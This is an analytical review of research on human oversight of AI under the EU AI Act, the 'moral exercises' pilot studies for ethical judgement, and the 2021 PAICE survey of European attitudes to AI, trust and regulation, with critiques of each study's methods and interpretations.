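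The division of roles is less clear than the paper suggests. A modeler who trains on arrests because convictions are hard to obtain influences every later decision. If the model is much less accurate for one group, the decision-maker cannot fully correct this by choosing a different threshold. The paper assigns final responsibility to the decision-maker but accepts that this person depends heavily on the modeler. A decision-maker who lacks the technical knowledge to question the model may be blamed for decisions over which they had very little control.

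### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act deals with this partly through human oversight, in which people supervise an AI system and can correct or overrule it. *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

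The organisation that uses the system has its own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article applies yet. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, and the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), calls the postponement of the high-risk rules its most consequential change. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament and Council of the EU also softened a broader duty on training, so that organisations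 must take measures to help their staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

### How well people supervise algorithms

The law assumes that a trained person with the power to overrule a system will use that power well. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, review evidence that people often fail in one of two opposite ways. Some rely too much on automated systems, and so make errors or miss things they would otherwise have caught. Others show algorithm aversion. In experiments published in 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake preferred human forecasts even when the algorithm was more accurate. Further studies found that people struggle to judge how well an algorithm performs. This may help to explain both failings, because a reviewer who cannot tell when the system is wrong has no good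 basis for overruling it.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias is therefore a weak safeguard. It might lead them to overrule more of the system's mistakes, but it might equally lead them to overrule more of its correct results.

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies the use of algorithms in government, drew a more radical conclusion in 2022. *Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Scantamburlo, Crafa and Grandi, summarises his argument that public bodies should move to institutional oversight, in which they justify an algorithm with evidence and submit it to democratic review. The burden would then fall on the police force that wants the tool rather than on the officer who has to approve its results. Institutional review can establish that a tool is acceptable in general, but somebody still has to notice when the tool could not take a suspect's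 circumstances into account.

### The moral exercises

Scantamburlo has also looked at how to prepare the people who build or oversee AI, working with Silvia Crafa, a computer scientist at Padua, and Giovanni Grandi of the University of Trieste. Their paper, presented at a conference in November 2023, proposes moral exercises, structured activities in which these people practise ethical judgement, first alone and then in a group. The idea draws on how small monastic communities made decisions together in the first millennium. The paper describes three exercises and illustrates them with the example of a hospital where a system, perhaps IBM's Watson, produces an unfavourable diagnosis with a probability of 90%.

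1. The medical team looks for shared values. Each member reflects alone, then the group talks until it reaches a common understanding, which may leave some disagreement. The team might settle on truthfulness, loyalty to patients and scientific accuracy.
2. The team tests a general rule. It takes a proposed action and asks, in the manner of Immanuel Kant, whether everyone could follow it in similar cases without violating those values. "Tell the truth" is one candidate. Another is to tell the patient that the diagnosis came from an AI tool, which the team might narrow to telling the patient only if the doctor fully agrees with the tool.
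3. The team applies prudence, or practical wisdom, to a hard case. If the patient is very fragile, it may be kinder to leave out some details, and the team consults other doctors and the family. It may find that its rule overlooked a whole class of patients, such as people with Alzheimer's disease, and go back to revise it. It may depart from the rule only if the shared values justify doing so.

The narrowed rule in the second exercise makes sense if a doctor who disagrees with the tool ignores its result. But a doctor who is merely unsure might still be influenced by it, and the rule would then hide the tool's role from the patient who has most reason to ask for a second opinion. Scantamburlo and colleagues accept that different groups may reach different conclusions from the same case, because they want to train judgement rather than certify answers. That leaves no way to detect when a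 group has reasoned sincerely to a bad rule. A patient taking part might have objected to this one, but according to the paper, such exercises typically take place among small groups of peers.

### Three pilot studies

Crafa and Scantamburlo tried the method with three groups in the second half of 2024. On 2 July, 13 employees of a digital services company took part in a half-day session at its Milan offices. Later that month, 20 participants joined a 90-minute session at a research workshop on AI ethics in Germany. On 13 December, 15 students at a German university also took part in a 90-minute session.

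Each group discussed one AI system. The employees discussed an assistant that their company was building to search its internal documents, while the researchers and the students discussed imaginary AI tutors at a university. Participants first worked alone, writing recommendations in a deliberately small space and choosing the most important one. The employees also listed risks. Participants then sat in a circle and read their choices aloud, without comment, while the others wrote down what they heard. Each person picked one recommendation from somebody else. In Milan, small groups then combined the results into a ranked list, but there was no time for this in the shorter sessions.

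The employees worried that the assistant would return outdated information and that colleagues would talk to one another less. They broadly agreed that a committee from several disciplines should monitor its quality. The company used a report of the session in later development. The students mostly asked for privacy and transparency, and wanted the chatbot to be only a first point of contact. One student said they would have put sustainability first if they had been working alone.

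Participants seem to have enjoyed the sessions. In the company's questionnaire, they rated their comfort at 4.8 out of 5 and how much the sessions stimulated ethical reflection at 4.2, and all of them fully agreed that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. They valued the reading rounds because everyone was heard, although some in Milan were uneasy about speaking in front of more senior colleagues. Several of the researchers wanted to repeat the exercise elsewhere, which led to the student session.

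Crafa and Scantamburlo conclude that moral exercises can contribute to "more effective human oversight". The pilots did not test this, because no participant reviewed an algorithm's decisions and there was no comparison group or before-and-after measurement. The evidence consists of worksheets, feedback and the observations of the two researchers, who also designed and moderated the sessions. They report questionnaire scores only for the company. They also credit the later sessions with helping participants find points of agreement by "elaborating insights", although those sessions omitted that step.

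Some of their interpretations are also open to doubt. They took emotional and personal notes as a sign of moral engagement, and suggested that the researchers' stock phrases, such as "human in the loop", might show only partial engagement. But a researcher may write "checking for bias" because it is good advice. The pilots do show that people in quite different settings will take such an exercise seriously, and that it can produce recommendations an organisation finds useful.

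The paper says that the effect on participants is hard to measure and suggests looking to psychology and education for methods. The exercises are aimed at moral dispositions, and the 2023 paper had already said that they are not meant to overcome reviewers' cognitive limits. They also cover choices made long before anyone reviews a result, including which fairness metric to use. One way to test their effect would be to give several teams the same conflict between metrics and ask outside judges, who did not know which teams had done the exercises, to compare their reasoning. That might fit the exercises' aim better than giving trained and untrained reviewers the same cases, including some in which the algorithm is wrong, and counting how often each group overrules it correctly.

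## A 2021 survey of 4,006 Europeans on AI, trust and regulation

Scantamburlo and colleagues from several disciplines wrote a questionnaire on public attitudes to AI, called PAICE (Perceptions on AI by the Citizens of Europe), for AI4EU, an EU-funded research project. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe*, by Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, reports how 4,006 adults answered it. It appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2025.

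An Italian market research agency collected the answers online from 1 to 15 June 2021, about six weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act and 17 months before the release of ChatGPT. It invited people who had already volunteered for an online panel and interviewed about 500 in each of eight countries: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain and Sweden. It set quotas for gender, age and area.

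The 2023 preprint called the sample random, but the journal version correctly calls it a quota sample. Quotas make a sample resemble the population in the chosen traits, but they cannot correct for other differences between people who join online panels and the general population. About 40% of the respondents had a university degree, whereas only 31% of Europeans had any tertiary education, including vocational courses. The overall figures also give each country equal weight, although Germany has more than four times as many people as Romania.

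The questionnaire had 14 main items on awareness, attitude and trust, and took about 20 minutes. It opened with a short definition of AI as computer systems that perform tasks usually requiring intelligence. Most items used a five-point scale, and the percentages below combine the top two points unless otherwise noted.

### What the respondents answered

Almost half of respondents (49.5%) said they had little or no knowledge of AI, and 20.9% rated their knowledge as advanced or expert. Even so, 63.4% approved of AI and 10.8% disapproved. Approval was highest for uses in law enforcement and the environment, at about 67% each, and lowest for human resources, at 47.3%.

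*European reactions to AI in full and flawed democracies* (Pham, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) reprints the wording of the law enforcement item, which gave the example of forecasting where crime is likely and sending police there. The item did not mention forecasts about individual suspects, so the figure for law enforcement does not show support for tools like HART.

Respondents also considered two scenarios. In the first, 44.7% felt comfortable with software that scored job applicants' CVs to decide who got an interview. In the second, 58.3% felt comfortable with a smart meter that advised a household on saving energy. The CV scenario involves a machine decision about a person, which may explain part of the gap. Both descriptions assured respondents that the companies anonymised the data, and the first added that the CV software was meant to make hiring objective (Barrué, Cortés and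 colleagues, 2021, *A European Survey on AI and Ethics*). Without those assurances, fewer respondents might well have felt comfortable.

Respondents then rated six measures that might increase trust in AI.

| Measure | Top rating | Top two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Clear information from the provider | 38.3% | 76.5% |
| Laws enforced by a national authority | 38.9% | 76.0% |
| Monitoring by independent experts | 37.8% | 75.3% |
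| Self-regulated codes of conduct | 29.8% | 70.7% |
| Voluntary certification | 27.4% | 68.2% |
| Diverse design teams and consultation | 24.6% | 64.4% |

Respondents rated how much they trusted different institutions to ensure that AI serves the public interest. Universities and research centres received one of the top two ratings from 67% of them, compared with 54.6% for technology companies, 53% for consumer associations and other civil society groups, 52.9% for the EU, 47.7% for national governments and 35.1% for social media companies.

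### Does approval come from ignorance?

Scantamburlo and colleagues find several "implicit contradictions" in these answers. The first is that people approve of AI while saying they know little about it. The researchers suggest that hype and fiction may have raised expectations, and they call the public's perception of AI "misguided". They give the attraction of ChatGPT as an example of poorly informed approval, although nobody surveyed in 2021 could have used it.

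Since 63.4% of respondents approved of AI and 49.5% said they knew little or nothing about it, at least about 13% of the sample must have done both, but the totals do not show whether the overlap was any larger. Feeling better informed generally went with more approval, and the breakdown by age suggests that ignorance was not the cause of approval. Among respondents aged 18 to 34, 32% claimed little or no knowledge and 70% approved, compared with 63% and 58% of those aged 55 to 75. Approval also rose with education, and people with no digital expertise were less positive than the rest.

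This comparison relies on people's own estimates of their knowledge. The closest the survey came to a test was a list of products that might contain AI. About half of respondents picked search engines and facial recognition apps, and about a third picked calculators. That suggests some confusion but is too little evidence to show how well the public understood AI.

A second supposed contradiction concerns the environment. Respondents liked the use of AI to protect it, yet only 5% made AI's social and environmental impact their first or second priority among seven ethical requirements. Scantamburlo and colleagues infer that people may not know about the harm AI does to the environment. But respondents were told to think about the CV software and the smart meter when answering this question. Someone worried about an unfair rejection or a leak of household data had good reason to put privacy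 or accuracy first, even if they knew how much electricity data centres use.

### Laws and the governments that make them

The paper also contrasts the 76% who considered national laws important with the 47.7% who trusted national governments. It suggests that the gap reflects a wider discontent with democracy, which could undermine enforcement of EU rules.

Since 76% of respondents valued laws and 47.7% trusted governments, at least 28% must have valued laws without trusting governments. A person may want a law because they distrust the people in power, and a law can restrain a police force as well as a company. This fits Scantamburlo's earlier argument that a legitimate system must give people the means to distrust it. Fewer respondents actively distrusted governments: 20.3% chose the bottom two ratings, and 32% chose the middle one.

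Respondents trusted technology companies more than national governments or the EU, by about seven percentage points over governments and under two over the EU. Barrué, Cortés and colleagues found this surprising in *A Survey on AI and Ethics*, the team's first summary, but the final paper gave it less attention. The finding complicates the case for regulation, because respondents trusted the companies to be regulated somewhat more than the governments that would regulate them.

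Clear information from providers and independent monitoring scored about the same as laws, and even voluntary codes reached 70.7%. Respondents rated each measure separately, so it was easy to endorse them all without having to choose between them. The measures differed a little more in their share of top ratings, which was about 38% to 39% for laws, provider information and monitoring, and 27% to 30% for codes and certification. Many people therefore seem to have preferred laws to self-regulation, but the survey cannot show that they preferred laws to openness by companies.

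A more recent poll gives stronger evidence of support for regulation because its question included a drawback. According to the European Commission's *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026), 80% of Europeans surveyed in February and March 2026 wanted careful regulation of AI development to ensure safety, even if it constrained developers. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) adds that only 15% favoured development without restrictions. The drawback falls on developers, though, rather than respondents. The question's wording matters, since *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites research in which support rose when people learned of specific risks, such as discrimination in automated decisions.

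Respondents knew much less about the EU's rules on AI than about its privacy law. While 65.6% had heard of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), only 29.8% had heard of the proposed AI Act and 28.3% of the Ethics Guidelines. Scantamburlo and colleagues see a gap between citizens and European policy, though they accept that the newness of these measures explains part of it. Newness may explain most of it, since the GDPR already applied to companies across Europe, whereas the AI Act had been proposed only six weeks before the survey. For such a recent proposal, 29.8% is surprisingly high, and some respondents may have falsely claimed to know it. The question listed three real initiatives but no invented one to detect such claims.

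### Education and the recommendations

In the survey, 71.4% agreed that education would improve trust in AI, but fewer, 61%, said they would take a free course. Among those with little knowledge, only about half were interested. The authors see this as a sign of hesitancy, especially among people who feel less competent. But a majority willing to study AI in their free time is not a poor result, and a person can support education for others without wanting a course. The low interest among the least confident is more worrying, because free online courses would mostly reach people who already feel at ease with technology.

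The recommendations address three problems the authors see: uninformed approval, distance from EU policy and weak engagement with education.

- To improve public information, they recommend more research on media coverage of AI, training for science journalists and clear material from public institutions.
- To bring people closer to policy, they want the EU to evaluate its existing forums for participation, explain risks and rules to groups such as children and older people, and hold local events in person.
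- In education, they want to find out whom existing courses exclude, bring the humanities into computer science degrees and reward researchers for working across disciplines.

The advice on local events and excluded groups follows fairly directly from the answers, but respondents were not asked about the proposals on degrees and research careers. The survey also gives no evidence that any of these measures would work. *Governing AI in the EU* (2025) links attendance at science museums and meetings to more positive views of AI, but people who already like technology may be more likely to attend. A more positive view also would not show that people had become better at judging when to trust an AI system.

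### What the trust score measures

No item in PAICE asks directly whether people trust AI. To build scores for awareness, attitude and trust, the authors used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds questions people tend to answer similarly. Their validated trust factor has only three items: trust in the EU, in civil society groups and in social media companies to ensure a beneficial use of AI. A respondent could trust the EU to control AI while thinking AI itself is unreliable.

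The awareness factor has a similar problem. For its seven items, respondents estimate how much AI is used in sectors such as insurance, finance and the military. Higher estimates raise the score whether or not they are correct, so someone who greatly overestimates the use of AI counts as very aware.

Recent data from Denmark and Romania, which Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) compared in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, suggest that trust in institutions is a poor proxy for trust in AI. In spring 2026, 67% of Danes and 25% of Romanians tended to trust their national parliament. Yet in a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne from late 2024 and early 2025, Romanians trusted AI slightly more than Danes did, scoring 4.1 out of 7 against 3.8.

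The three PAICE items concern trust in institutions to look after the public interest in AI, which is narrower than general trust in institutions. It is closer to what KPMG calls confidence in AI governance, the strongest predictor of trust in AI in KPMG's multi-country model, with a coefficient of 0.62 against 0.11 for knowledge and training. The PAICE items may therefore help to predict trust in AI, but they do not measure it.

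The paper also reports inconsistent correlations between trust and attitude. The figure is 0.37 in the factor analysis, the weakest of the three correlations, but 0.58 a few paragraphs later, the strongest. The paper does not explain the difference.

Two follow-up papers co-authored by Scantamburlo use the same 2021 answers but build different scores. Pham and colleagues combine the ratings of the six measures into a factor called "trust in AI solutions". This name is misleading, because people who distrust AI have good reason to rate laws and monitoring as very important. In places they also call trust in all six organisations "trust in government entities", although the six include technology and social media companies. They report an average of about 3.7 out of 5 for trust in the six organisations, but the published answers to those items average about 3.4.

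### Differences between countries and communities

Approval of AI was close to 80% in Romania and Spain but below 50% in France. Italy and Poland were also relatively positive, while Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were more sceptical. Scantamburlo and colleagues note that the sceptical countries are richer and that their citizens rate their own digital skills higher in a separate European survey. They suggest that people in poorer and less digitally skilled countries may welcome AI as an equalising force.

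Their own survey data contradict the part of the explanation about skills. Respondents in Spain and Italy reported the strongest digital skills, with 82.9% and 79.8% at an intermediate or advanced level, while France and Germany had the largest shares of people who felt less competent. Across the whole sample, people without digital expertise were less favourable to AI, which is also the opposite of what the explanation would predict if it applied to individuals.

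The use of an online panel may explain some of the differences. In 2021 only 28% of Romanians had at least basic digital skills, so people who answer online surveys there were probably less typical of their country than Dutch respondents were of theirs. Pham, O'Sullivan and colleagues, in *Addressing Digital and AI Skills Gaps in European Living Areas* (2024), cite a 2021 Eurobarometer survey of all 27 EU countries. Across the EU, 61% expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years, close to PAICE's 63.4% approval. But Romania had the lowest figure, 49%, despite being one of the two most approving countries in PAICE. The survey questions differed, since one was about expected effects and the other about approval, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

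The 2025 follow-up groups the countries by the quality of their democracy, using an index from the Economist Intelligence Unit. Respondents in the three "flawed" democracies (Italy, Poland and Romania) had an average attitude score of 3.85 out of 5, against 3.54 in the five "full" ones. Pham and colleagues suggest that people in full democracies expect more accountability, or that people elsewhere hope AI will make up for weak institutions, but they did not test either explanation. With only eight countries, any other difference between the two groups, such as income, could produce the same result. In their fuller statistical model, the type of democracy had very little effect on either trust score. According to the abstract, "trust in AI solutions" did not differ significantly between the groups, but the results show a small, significant difference of 4.02 against 3.91.

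The 2024 paper compares communities of fewer than 30,000 people with larger ones. Residents of the smaller communities rated their digital skills lower, but not their knowledge of AI. They also scored 0.06 and 0.07 points lower on the two trust factors, on a five-point scale. These gaps are too small to support special policies for small towns, and they would not be significant under a stricter test that corrected for the four comparisons.

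### An unusual result for women and men

In PAICE, 68% of women and 59% of men approved of AI, and 43% of women said they had little or no knowledge of it, compared with 55% of men. The preprint gives the same figures. In the 2021 Eurobarometer, by contrast, 66% of men and 57% of women expected AI to have a positive effect. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite an Italian study in which women were more concerned than men, but they do not discuss how this conflicts with their own results.

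The two gaps are the same size and run in opposite directions. Swapped gender labels in the PAICE data could explain this, though that is only a guess, and so could an unusual group of volunteers. The follow-up papers use the same data, so they cannot settle the question. The 2025 paper reports that women in full democracies were more positive about AI, and notes that this conflicts with a German study. Its text and table contradict each other on which attitudes differ by gender in flawed democracies. Checking the gender coding against the original responses before using the result would show whether the labels were swapped.

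### How far the answers hold today

PAICE contains evidence that some answers change easily. Near the start, 53.4% of respondents said AI affected their daily lives. When asked again at the end, 62.2% did. The authors call this a rise of 10 percentage points, though it is 8.8, and present it as a sign that the questionnaire makes people think. The change also shows that about 20 minutes of questions about AI can shift an answer by nearly as much as the gap between women and men.

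Since then, many Europeans have used AI knowingly for the first time. By the end of 2025, 63% of people in nine countries had tried ChatGPT, according to CEDMO's *ChatGPT is Widely Known Across Europe*. Scepticism was strongest in France and Germany, which were also among the more sceptical countries in 2021.

Other recent surveys give a less favourable picture than PAICE, partly because their questions differ. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, reported by IT-Online, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. Many in that last group might have ticked "approve" in 2021. About half of Italians were mainly concerned, although Italy was among the more positive countries in PAICE. Davies (2025) reports that 46% of people in five large Western European countries felt positive about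 businesses using new technology, but that question measures attitudes to companies as well as to AI.

The alternative to AI that a survey question offers matters most for decisions at work. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), which surveyed ten countries, including all eight in PAICE, found that 90% preferred a human boss to a flawless AI. The PAICE scenario on CVs offered no human alternative, so its 44.7% comfort level does not measure how many applicants would choose the software over a recruiter.

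These differences do not show that Europeans have turned against AI since 2021, because the questions are too different. When pollsters have repeated a question, the results have not all moved in one direction. Lucau and colleagues report that between 2017 and 2024, the share of people with a positive view of robots and AI at work rose four percentage points in Denmark, to 86%, and fell four in Romania, to 55%.
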